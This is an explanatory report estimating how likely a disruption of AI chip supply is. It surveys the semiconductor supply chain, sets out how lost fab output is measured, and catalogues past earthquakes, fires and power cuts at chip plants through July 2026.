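# The risk of an interruption in compute supply, estimated from past semiconductor disruptions

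## How AI chips are made, and why their supply can be interrupted

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train each leading artificial intelligence (AI) model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together, then need more chips to run the finished model for users. Compute is the computing capacity available for both purposes, measured in arithmetic operations or equivalent chips. It has grown quickly for more than a decade because chipmakers have delivered more and better processors every year. These come from a small number of factories, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea. Earthquakes, fires, power cuts and shortages of materials have stopped such factories before, and a war over Taiwan could stop many of them at once.

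An AI chip combines a processor designed for AI arithmetic with fast memory in a single package. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, called graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Both companies hire contract manufacturers to make their chips, which pass through many firms in several countries before they are ready to use.

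### From quartz to data centre

Production starts with quartz, which chemical plants refine into silicon with fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. Wafer makers melt this silicon, pull it into a single large crystal, saw the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across and polish them. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make roughly half of the world's wafers.

The wafers then go to a fab, a factory that builds chips on them layer by layer. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive liquid (photoresist), project a pattern onto it, and etch the pattern into the film with reactive gases. Then they clean, polish and measure the wafer and start the next layer. An advanced chip has around eighty patterned layers and needs more than a thousand steps. A common rule of thumb is that each patterned layer takes a day to a day and a half, so the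 cycle time, the time a wafer spends in the fab, is three to four months.

The fab's inputs include neon for some of the lasers, helium for cooling and fluorine compounds for etching. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group counted as many as 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of precision equipment, Tom's Hardware reported. They also found more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region held over 65% of the world market.

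TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is far ahead of its competitors at the fab stage. It took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, while Samsung of South Korea had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, so buyers have become more dependent on it during the AI boom. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the market researcher TrendForce, which is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's figure for the second quarter of 2026.

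Both numbers understate AI's dependence because they cover contract chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, while Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all buy most or all of their leading AI processors from TSMC. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter came from the 2-nanometre process, 33% from 3 nanometres and 28% from 5 nanometres. The three newest generations, which matter most for AI, thus brought in more than two thirds of TSMC's wafer revenue.

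That same 2021 study is the source of an often-repeated estimate that 92% of the most advanced capacity is in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea, which is now out of date. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). It is unclear how much of a fallback they offer. Samsung's share of the contract market has shrunk since the 2021 study, and Counterpoint Research says Samsung must still improve its yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work, to win advanced orders.

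ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The newest type costs more than 60 billion yen apiece, according to the Japanese business magazine FACTA's *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026). ASML itself depends on 5,100 suppliers, by the count in its *Strategic report*. A halt at TSMC would stop AI chip production, but if ASML stopped delivering machines, existing fabs would keep running for as long as they could get spare parts and service engineers, and the loss would mainly be to future growth.

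While the fab makes the processor, other plants make its memory. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching numbers, and ordinary memory cannot supply them fast enough. Memory makers therefore stack eight, twelve or more thin memory dies (a die is a single piece of patterned silicon) and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. They sell the stack as high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each processor in Nvidia's Blackwell generation carries eight such stacks.

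Only three companies sell HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research, 2026). SK Hynix's lead is less secure than those shares suggest. It had 64% a year earlier, having built its lead as a key supplier to Nvidia (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung passed SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of 8.7 billion dollars against 7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred these figures from South Korean export statistics, not from reported results. The two companies' plants are close enough together that it could use data from just three provinces.

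Competition between suppliers gives buyers some protection, since a fault at one company need not stop the others. But the same three firms also held 87% of the whole market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so they already own most of the production lines that could be converted to HBM. The newest generation, HBM4, also makes memory supply depend on contract fabs, because the bottom die of each stack is now a logic chip. Samsung makes its own, and SK Hynix buys them from TSMC.

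The last manufacturing stage is advanced packaging. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon wiring, then mount the assembly on a circuit board no larger than a hand. TSMC also leads in packaging. A shortage of any one part limits the supply of finished chips. According to Counterpoint Research, AI demand exceeded supply for both advanced wafers and advanced packaging in the third quarter of 2026. Foxconn, Quanta and other mostly Taiwanese firms then build the packages into servers, which the buyer installs in a data centre with power and cooling ready.

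The times below are typical values, good to within a few weeks.

| Step | Typical time | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon to polished wafer | Several weeks | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO |
| Processor wafer in the fab | Three to four months | TSMC |
| Memory wafer and stacking (alongside the processor) | About half a year | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging and testing | One to two months | TSMC |
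| Server assembly and installation | One to two months | Foxconn, Quanta |

A processor that goes into use in December therefore began production in spring or early summer, and its memory began even earlier. If a fab stopped today, chips already in packaging and assembly would keep arriving at data centres for two to four months. If it restarted with empty lines, data centres would wait a full cycle time plus another two to four months for new chips.

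### What a halt costs

A fab cannot pause the way a car plant can. Many steps must follow one another within hours, because bare surfaces react with air and photoresist degrades, and engineers scrap wafers that wait too long. In a power cut, vacuum chambers lose their vacuum, furnaces cool, and the fans that keep the air clean may stop. An earthquake can crack the quartz tubes inside furnaces and knock lithography machines out of alignment. Before production resumes, engineers must bring each machine back to its working temperature and vacuum, run test wafers through it and measure the results, and the machines do not all return to service on the same day.

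One can write the loss as a sum, in days of normal output:

lost days = h + m × r + s × C

Here h is the length of the full stop, r is the length of the recovery that follows, and C is the cycle time, all in days. The variable m is the average share of output missing during the recovery, and s is the share of wafers in process that engineers scrap. The last term uses C because a fab with a cycle time of C days always has about C days' worth of output in process.

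In a hypothetical example, a factory with a cycle time of 100 days stops for one day, runs at half speed for the next ten, and scraps a tenth of the wafers in process. It loses one day of output from the stop, five from the slow recovery, and ten from the scrapped wafers, for a total of 16 days.

That figure is a little too high. Wafers visit the same kinds of machines dozens of times, so each scrapped wafer frees the machine time it would have used later, and the fab can use that time to process more new wafers. If the scrapped wafers were halfway through on average, the fab wasted only half the work that finished wafers need, and the eventual loss from scrap falls towards five days. The replacements still take a full cycle time to finish, so customers face the larger shortfall first and get part of it back months later.

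A fab cannot scrap more wafers than it holds, so the scrap term is at most one cycle time of production. Scrap accounts for most of the lost output in a short halt, but little of it in a halt that lasts a year.

A fab with idle capacity could make up the rest of its lost output, but the advanced fabs have almost none. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at full capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research expects contract chipmakers in general to stay busy through 2027. Under those conditions, lost output can't be recovered until someone adds capacity.

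### Why a new fab takes years

Adding capacity is slow even with unlimited money. A fab needs clean-room air, foundations that damp vibration, and its own plants for ultrapure water and gases. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Companies build faster in Taiwan, where contractors and suppliers have more practice, but a fab there still normally takes two to three years.

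Chipmakers also have to wait for lithography machines. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, down from 380 the year before, and ended the year with unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, more than a full year's sales. In October 2026, Shilov reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand for the machines would probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers were keen to place orders for as late as 2030. A chipmaker that lost its machines in a disaster would have to wait behind existing orders unless ASML or its other customers let it go first.

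Chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after a lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Much of that time is spent installing several hundred other machines and raising the yield. To raise the yield, engineers adjust a recipe, run wafers through the line and examine the result. Each round takes a full cycle time, so they can complete only three or four a year.

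Chipmakers can raise output more quickly by speeding up the machines they already own, though this doesn't help a fab that has been destroyed. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and heise online reported strong interest in upgrades for older machines.

A chip designer also cannot switch manufacturers quickly, because a processor design fits one manufacturer's process. Moving it to Samsung or Intel means redoing much of the physical layout, making new masks (the plates that carry the patterns) and testing the result, which takes a year or more. Governments have looked at duplicating the supply chain. The 2021 study estimated that full self-sufficiency in every major region would initially cost $900 billion to $1.2 trillion, and $45 to $125 billion more each year after that. No government has attempted it on that scale.

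### Why chips matter to AI

Developers improve AI models with compute, data and algorithms. Data is the text, images, recordings, worked solutions and graded tasks from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model, and algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less compute. AI scaling means increasing all three inputs. In May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) put steadily growing resources first among the ways developers had advanced their models up to then, though the balance among the inputs changes over time. The inputs can also partly replace one another. A company short of chips can still look for better algorithms, but its researchers need chips to run the experiments that test them.

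For that reason, a loss of chips need not produce an equal loss of progress. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and a one-day stop at one fab would be hard to distinguish from the industry's ordinary delays, but losing most of Taiwan's output for a year would be a much larger disruption. An estimate of the risk to compute supply should therefore give the annual probability of a loss of chip output large enough to slow AI, and the effect that loss would have.

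## What counts as an interruption

Estimating the annual probability of a loss of chip output requires counting past losses, and the count depends heavily on the definition of a loss. News reports use "chip disruption" for a clean-room fire, a ban on sales to China, and a year in which demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, but only the fire cuts the output of a working plant.

An interruption is an unplanned event that cuts chip output below what the existing plants would normally have made over the same weeks. That baseline doesn't depend on customer orders or on how many fabs the company might have built. The definition excludes scheduled maintenance and deliberate cuts, such as those memory makers made in 2023 after prices collapsed.

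Suppose a fab normally makes 100 chips a week. If customers want 120, there is a shortage but no interruption, because output has not fallen. A fire that cuts output to 90 is an interruption, even if customers want only 80 that week and there is no shortage. If a government bans sales to one country and other buyers take the chips, output stays at 100 but customers in that country lose their supply. If the owner hoped to reach 150 a week next year but reaches 130, capacity has grown more slowly than planned. These events have different causes, so how often one happens is a poor guide to how often another will.

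### The choices behind a count

How large an accident looks depends on whose output one measures. The table shows a hypothetical fab that stops completely for ten days. The fab makes 20% of its owner's advanced chips, 15% of the world's advanced logic (processors, as opposed to memory) and 40% of the world's AI processors.

| Whose output | Share lost | Loss, in days of normal output |
|---|---|---|
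| The fab | 100% | 10 |
| The owner's advanced chips | 20% | 2 |
| The world's advanced logic | 15% | 1.5 |
| The world's AI processors | 40% | 4 |

The last row matters most for AI, but chipmakers rarely publish which fab makes which customer's processors, so analysts often have to use the third row. This understates the loss to AI if AI production is concentrated in the affected fab, and overstates it if the fab mostly makes phone chips.

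The minimum duration ought to depend on how much stock buyers hold. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) put buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get at 40 days in 2019 and under five days in 2021. It drew on more than 150 company responses to a request made in September 2021. A halt of two or three weeks at a chip plant could therefore close an American factory that held three to five days of chips, but a factory with 40 days of chips could have kept working.

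Chips still in packaging when a fab stops delay the gap in deliveries to AI companies but do not make it smaller, because buyers were already expecting those chips.

The length of an interruption also depends on whether it ends when production restarts, when output returns to normal, or when the backlog is cleared. The fab in the earlier example stops for a day and runs at half speed for the next ten, so it restarts after one day and returns to full output after eleven. By then it has lost six days of output, not counting scrapped wafers. If it can run 2% above its normal rate, it needs 300 days to clear the backlog. If it has no spare capacity, it never clears it.

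The return to full output is the most useful of the three end points. Companies tend to announce the restart, which makes halts look short, and when the backlog clears depends more on spare capacity and demand than on the damage. Full output is better measured by the rate at which machines process wafers than by the number of finished wafers, which can fall again weeks later when the gaps left by scrapped wafers reach the end of the line.

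### Measuring the loss

Share and duration combine into a single measure:

lost output = share of output lost × time for which it is lost

A plant that runs 10% below normal output for a 30-day month loses 0.1 × 30 = 3 days of normal output, the same as a plant that stops completely for three days. If each plant normally makes 100,000 wafers a month, each loses 10,000. When the share of output lost changes from day to day, the total loss is the sum of the daily losses.

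Losses at different plants can also be added, once each is weighted by the plant's share of world output. If a plant with 5% of world output stops for 20 days and another with 3% stops for 10, the world loses 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 days of output.

Multiplying the share of output lost by the duration can hide what kind of event it was. A loss of 1% for 300 days also comes to three days of lost output, but nobody outside the company could tell it from ordinary variation in yield. A catalogue of interruptions still needs a minimum share of output lost, if only because smaller losses never reach the public record.

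Even a worldwide loss of three days' output is hard to see in industry totals, since it is only 0.8% of a year's output. Chipmakers' estimates move by more than that from quarter to quarter. As late as December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) raised the company's estimate of DRAM demand growth for 2025 from a percentage in the high teens to one in the low twenties. A loss of a full month, or 8% of a year's output, would be easy to see.

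That suggests two thresholds. An event enters the catalogue if a fab lost at least a day of its normal output, which is a low enough bar to leave enough events to estimate how often plants stop. It counts as large if the world lost at least a month of AI chip output, for example through a total halt for one month or the loss of half of output for two. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and setting the upper one at three weeks or six would be just as defensible.

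### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The best-known chip shortage of recent years came mostly from a surge in demand. TechCentral reported in April 2021 that it started with overbooked factories in Taiwan in late 2020, and that a fire in Japan, a freeze in Texas and a drought in Taiwan then made it worse. The U.S. Department of Commerce adds that some equipment and components were already scarce before 2020, and that pandemic closures also reduced production while demand was rising.

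Its figures on plant use are the best evidence that demand came first. From the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, fabs ran at over 90% of capacity, which is very high for plants that need regular maintenance. Chipmakers sold more than a trillion chips in 2021, a record according to TechCentral. Median demand for the chips that buyers named in their replies was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. That number probably overstates the increase for chips in general, since buyers named the ones they had trouble getting.

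Average capacity use across the industry can barely change when a plant stops. A fab with 1% of world capacity could close for a quarter and lower the average by only one percentage point. A catalogue of interruptions should therefore list each accident of 2020 and 2021 separately, with the loss it caused, and leave out the shortage as a whole.

Carmakers still built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, because they could not finish a car that lacked even one cheap microcontroller. But the scarcest parts were microcontrollers, analogue chips and optical sensors made on processes between 40 and 250 nanometres, or in some cases older ones. AI developers were buying processors made at 7 or 8 nanometres. An estimate of the risk to AI compute that treated these years as one long interruption would mostly reflect the market for car parts.

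### Export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that, under this arrangement, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

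Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping them. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia has also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

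The export controls have reduced the supply of chips to Chinese AI companies for more than four years and have no end date. They have not changed world output, because TSMC makes as many wafers as before and AI chips are scarce enough that other buyers can take the capacity. A forecast of when AI in general will reach some level of ability should therefore not count the controls as an interruption, but a forecast of how far Chinese developers will lag behind American ones should treat them as one of the most important.

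Some export controls are harder to classify. In spring 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of about 4.5 billion dollars, largely for stock and orders it no longer expected to use. Wafers used for chips that cannot be sold are lost to all buyers. Controls on chipmaking equipment are also hard to classify. A ban on selling new machines to Chinese fabs slows the growth of capacity there, but a ban on spare parts and repairs for installed machines would be an interruption, because it would cut the output of existing plants.

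### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices in 2026 look like those that follow a disaster. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later, as Herbst reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). Micron's chief executive said the company could meet only half to two thirds of demand, Tom's Hardware reported.

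Memory is short because demand from AI data centres has grown faster than supply, not because of a disaster. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory, measured in bits, in 2026 than in 2025. In October it forecast that DRAM shipments would grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, with supply still short of demand (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

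Even so, buyers of ordinary memory have seen their supply shrink, which feels much like an interruption. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. In an invented example, a memory maker has 100 identical lines, each making one unit of ordinary DRAM, and converts 15 of them to HBM. It now makes 85 units of ordinary DRAM and 5 of HBM, 90 in all. Its output in bits has fallen by 10%, although every line is running at full capacity. Anyone counting bits would record an interruption when the company had only changed its product, which is a good reason to count wafers instead.

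That change favours AI companies. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the largest cloud and AI firms get priority access to HBM and can afford the higher prices, while makers of phones, laptops and cars compete for what remains. A moderate accident at a DRAM plant would therefore probably take memory from phone makers before it took much from AI data centres, but the same would not be true of an accident on an HBM line.

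Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026), and SK Hynix has said it will continue until 2030. Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts because worried customers sign long contracts, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. The market researcher IDC (2026) adds that the big producers are deliberately limiting growth to put profitability ahead of volume. The shortage is therefore partly deliberate, but it still does not count as an interruption.

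### TSMC's caution

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 essay in a technology strategy newsletter, makes a stronger version of the same complaint about processors. It argues that TSMC's reluctance to build is a bigger danger to the AI industry than the risk that China destroys TSMC's fabs, and that this reluctance is already doing damage.

TSMC's annual capital spending rose sharply in 2021 but fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a rush to build data centres. It rose to $41 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026. New fabs are slow to build, so TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Wei said customers were telling TSMC that its silicon, more than electric power, was the bottleneck.

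Stratechery does not call TSMC's cautious building irrational, because nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are in its plants and remain if demand disappears. Caution protects TSMC from that risk but leaves its customers at risk of losing revenue because they have too few chips. On this view, only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build faster.

That last step looks too strong, because customers can also take the risk back by contract, as memory customers have begun to do. Evertiq reports that by October 2026 Micron had signed 26 multi-year agreements under which customers must pay whether or not they take the chips, with commitments of $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. TSMC's customers could offer something similar.

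Slower growth in capacity can reduce chip supply as much as a stoppage. Suppose, using invented rates, that TSMC's AI capacity could have grown by 30% a year but grew by 20% instead. After three years it would be 1.73 times its starting level instead of 2.20 times, a shortfall of 21%. In that year AI developers would be missing as many chips as if every line had stopped for two and a half months.

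But this loss can't be counted as an event, because nobody can name the day it began. Its size also depends on how much TSMC should have built, which reasonable people disagreed about in 2023 and still do. It belongs with power, money and construction times among the limits on how fast compute can grow. A low estimate of the risk from interruptions is not evidence that those limits are loose.

### Loose and strict counts

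The table applies three rules to the same episodes, all since 2020.

| Rule | What qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Some buyers could not get the chips they wanted | The 2020–2023 shortage, export controls, the memory shortage, the shortage of AI processors | 4 |
| An unplanned event cost a fab at least a day of output | The Japanese fire and the Texas freeze, among others | 2 or more |
| An unplanned event cost the world a month of AI chip output | None | 0 |

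The loosest rule gives an average of more than one episode every two years from 2020 to 2026, while the strictest gives none. Combining the loosest rule's rate with the damage implied by the last row would badly overstate the risk.

The middle row is the hardest to fill in. The Texas freeze stopped plants belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon, so a tally by company would count it three times. Counting it once, by cause, is better for estimating risk because the three stoppages were not independent. The Taiwanese drought qualifies only if some fab ran below its normal rate, and a fab that brought in water by lorry may not have. A fab can also lose a day of output to a short power dip or a contaminated batch, but companies often don't disclose these, so any published total for this row is a minimum.

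## Earthquakes, fires and other halts at chip plants

Since 1999, earthquakes, fires, power failures, contaminated materials and a computer virus have each cut output at large chip plants. The table lists the best-documented cases. "Restart" and "full output" are measured in days from the event, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Plant | Cause | Restart | Full output | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
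| 21 Sep 1999 | Hsinchu fabs, Taiwan | Earthquake, blackout | Several | 14 or more | – |
| 11 Mar 2011 | Renesas, Naka, Japan | Earthquake | 82 | About 200 | – |
| 4 Sep 2013 | SK Hynix, Wuxi, China | Fire | 3 | Several months | – |
| 6 Feb 2016 | TSMC, Tainan | Earthquake | Several | Weeks | Up to 1% of quarterly shipments (forecast) |
| 14 Apr 2016 | Sony, Kumamoto, Japan | Earthquakes | About 35 | Months | – |
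| 14 Apr 2016 | Renesas, Kawashiri, Japan | Earthquakes | 8 | 38 | – |
| 3 Aug 2018 | TSMC, several fabs | Computer virus | 1–2 | 3 | NT$2.6 billion |
| Jan 2019 | TSMC, Tainan | Bad photoresist | No full stop | – | $550 million of sales delayed |
| 15 Jun 2019 | Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan | 13-minute power cut | – | About 30 | 6 exabytes of flash memory (Western Digital only) |
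| 20 Oct 2020 | Asahi Kasei, Nobeoka, Japan | Fire | Never | Never | The fab |
| 16 Feb 2021 | Samsung, Austin, Texas | Freeze, power cut | – | About 40 | About 71,000 wafers |
| 19 Mar 2021 | Renesas, Naka | Fire | 29 | 97 | – |
| 22 Jan 2022 | Toshiba, Oita, Japan | Earthquake | 23 | 37 | – |
| Early 2022 | Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan | Contaminated materials | – | Weeks | At least 6.5 exabytes (Western Digital only) |
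| 5 Jul 2022 | Renesas, Kawashiri | Lightning | – | 6 | A week's production value |
| 3 Apr 2024 | TSMC, Taiwan | Earthquake | Under 1 | 1 in Tainan, longer elsewhere | NT$3 billion |
| 21 Jan 2025 | TSMC, Tainan | Earthquake | Under 2 | 2 at the newest fab | NT$5.3 billion |
| 27 Dec 2025 | TSMC, Hsinchu | Earthquake | Under 2 | About 2 (forecast) | – |
| 28 Jul 2026 | TSMC, Kumamoto | Earthquake | – | 6 | – |
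| 28 Jul 2026 | Sony, Kumamoto | Earthquake | 7 | About 18 (forecast) | – |
| 28 Jul 2026 | Renesas, Nishiki, Japan | Earthquake | 1 | 3 | – |
| 28 Jul 2026 | Renesas, Kawashiri | Earthquake | 7 | 26 | – |
| 28 Jul 2026 | Mitsubishi Electric, Kumamoto | Earthquake | 2 | 29 at most | – |

Companies often define full output by wafer input, the number of new wafers a fab starts. A plant that scrapped most of its unfinished wafers can therefore reach "full output" and still have little to ship for weeks.

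Companies seldom publish a plant's share of world output, so only rough figures exist. Yokkaichi made about a third of the world's flash memory in 2019, and Wuxi made more than a tenth of its DRAM in 2013. Renesas sells roughly 30% of the microcontrollers in cars, but they come from several plants. Sony is the largest maker of image sensors, and its Kumamoto plant makes four million a day, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony makes 4 million image sensors a day at this plant*.

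Few of these plants made chips for AI. One exception is the TSMC fab in Tainan that received a bad batch of photoresist in January 2019. It ran the 12- and 16-nanometre processes, which Nvidia was using for its data-centre GPUs at the time. The fab kept running, but TSMC had to scrap the affected wafers. It expected to make up the lost sales in the following quarter.

Some of the shortest faults caused some of the larger losses. The 13-minute power cut at Yokkaichi disrupted production for about a month. Three years later, lightning caused a momentary voltage drop at Renesas' Kawashiri plant, and the company lost about a week's worth of production (SemiMedia's *Renesas*, 2022). TSMC acknowledges in its annual report for 2024 that power cuts, dips and surges have sometimes interrupted its operations, but gives no dates or losses, so the table leaves them out.

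### TSMC and the earthquake of January 2025

The magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 21 January 2025 matters most for AI because it struck near Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3- and 5-nanometre chips. In a statement on 10 February, TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage and normal water and power supplies. But the earthquake and its aftershocks, which continued through the Lunar New Year holiday, ruined some wafers that were in production.

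The halt was short at Fab 18, the most important fab, which makes the 3- and 5-nanometre chips. It was fully running again by 23 January, according to Taiwanese press reports collected in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). Fab 14, an older plant that makes less advanced chips, still had no clear recovery date the next day.

TSMC did not say how many wafers it scrapped. The *Liberty Times*, citing supply-chain sources, put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 in Fab 18 and more than 30,000 in Fab 14, or at least 55,000 in all. TSMC can make about 17 million 300-millimetre-equivalent wafers a year, so 55,000 is a little over one day of the company's capacity.

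The financial loss is a rough check on the press estimate of 55,000 wafers. TSMC estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, about $160 million or 0.6% of the quarter's revenue. That is roughly $2,900 per wafer, while a finished 3-nanometre wafer sells for nearly $20,000. Much of the gap arises because insurers paid part of the bill, more than half of the wafers were of older and cheaper types, and TSMC had not yet spent the full cost of making the unfinished ones. The press estimate could still be too high.

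TSMC told investors to expect first-quarter revenue near the bottom of its range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion, and left its full-year outlook unchanged. Its revenue for the quarter was $25.5 billion, slightly above the middle of the range.

TSMC had some slack that winter. TrendForce estimated that its older processes were running at 70 to 80% of capacity, and thought most customers for advanced chips were building up stock and could wait. The 3-nanometre lines are now full, so TSMC could replace wafers ruined by a similar earthquake only by delaying other orders.

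TSMC lost less in the much stronger earthquake of 3 April 2024, which had its epicentre off Taiwan's east coast and a published magnitude of 7.1 to 7.4. *TSMC shrugs off Taiwan's biggest earthquake in 25 years* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that 70% of the company's machines were running again within ten hours and that its EUV machines were unharmed. By the next night the figure was over 80%, and the Tainan site was back to normal, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Over 80% of Facilities Restored... Construction of New Plant Resumes"*. Local media estimated the damage at $60 million, a number TSMC said was not its own. TSMC later booked a loss of NT$3 billion after insurance, about 50% more than the media estimate.

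The earthquake of 27 December 2025 had a magnitude of 7.0 but was deep and off Taiwan's north-east coast. TSMC evacuated a few fabs in Hsinchu, and supply-chain sources expected it to be close to full production two days later, according to press reports cited in TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). A large memory fab in Taoyuan had broken furnace tubes and needed at least three to five days to recover. The *Liberty Times* estimated that the whole industry lost tens of billions of New Taiwan dollars, but also said the damage was less severe than in April 2024, when TSMC lost NT$3 billion. The two claims are consistent only if the larger figure includes insured losses and many other companies.

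### The Renesas fire of 2021

Renesas took much longer to recover from a fire in 2021, because it had to replace machines. On 19 March, an electrical fault ignited a plating machine in the N3 building of its Naka factory, north-east of Tokyo. The building makes chips, mostly microcontrollers for cars, on 300-millimetre wafers. The fire destroyed about 600 square metres, or 5% of the clean room, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fire at Automotive Semiconductor Factory*. Production stopped throughout the building, because smoke spreads particles and corrosive residue well beyond the flames. It restarted on 17 April.

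Renesas had to replace 23 machines, and deliveries ran late. It had hoped to restore full capacity in May, but the last machine, a polisher, arrived only on 27 May, and the building was at 88% at the end of the month (Renesas, 2021). Starting up the remaining equipment took nearly four more weeks. The building returned to its earlier production level on 24 June (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021).

These dates suggest that the fire cut output by roughly 55 days of normal production, or 15% of a year's, before counting scrapped wafers. The fire burned for less than a day, but the building made nothing for 29 days. If production then rose in a straight line from zero to 88% over the 44 days to the end of May, the building lost the equivalent of another 25 days in that period. It lost one or two more by 24 June. The straight line probably overstates the loss slightly, since the building must have restarted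 somewhat above zero.

The same factory took twice as long to recover from the earthquake of 11 March 2011. Renesas restarted production there on 1 June and regained its earlier capacity at the end of September, even though carmakers and suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help with repairs.

In both cases, the speed of recovery depended on how fast engineers could repair or replace machines. Most of the machines at Naka were of types that several suppliers make. A chipmaker that lost EUV machines in a fire would have to wait in ASML's long queue for replacements. No fire on record has destroyed an EUV machine, so past recoveries don't include that wait, and the 97 days at Naka are probably too optimistic a guide to a serious fire in a leading fab.

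### Kumamoto, July 2026

The Kumamoto earthquake of 28 July 2026 is unusually useful evidence because it stopped plants belonging to four chipmakers, most of which published recovery dates. It had a magnitude of 7.1 (Chen, *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*, 2026). Shaking reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, in Uki and Hikawa. In Kikuyo, where TSMC and Sony have their plants, it reached 5+, strong enough to topple furniture. At least 38 people died.

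TSMC runs its plant through a subsidiary, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM). The plant makes chips at 12 to 28 nanometres, mainly for cars and image sensors, so its halt had no direct effect on AI processors. TSMC confirmed the building was safe on the day of the earthquake. By the next day, water and power were normal, and engineers were inspecting and recalibrating the machines, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC*.

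Published accounts disagree about when the fab recovered, but six days is the better figure. TSMC announced on 3 August, after six days, that production was normal, as 김 reported in *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개* (2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) and Chiang's *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations* (2026) both reported this on 4 August. Sourceability's *Japan 7.1 earthquake raises chip concerns amidst historic growth*, dated 11 August, described the fab as still under inspection more than a week after the earthquake.

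Sony's recovery is harder to date. It began a staged restart on 4 August and expected to reach its earlier level by mid-August. Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026), published on 20 August, repeats only that forecast, despite its headline. Sony probably recovered about two and a half to three weeks after the earthquake.

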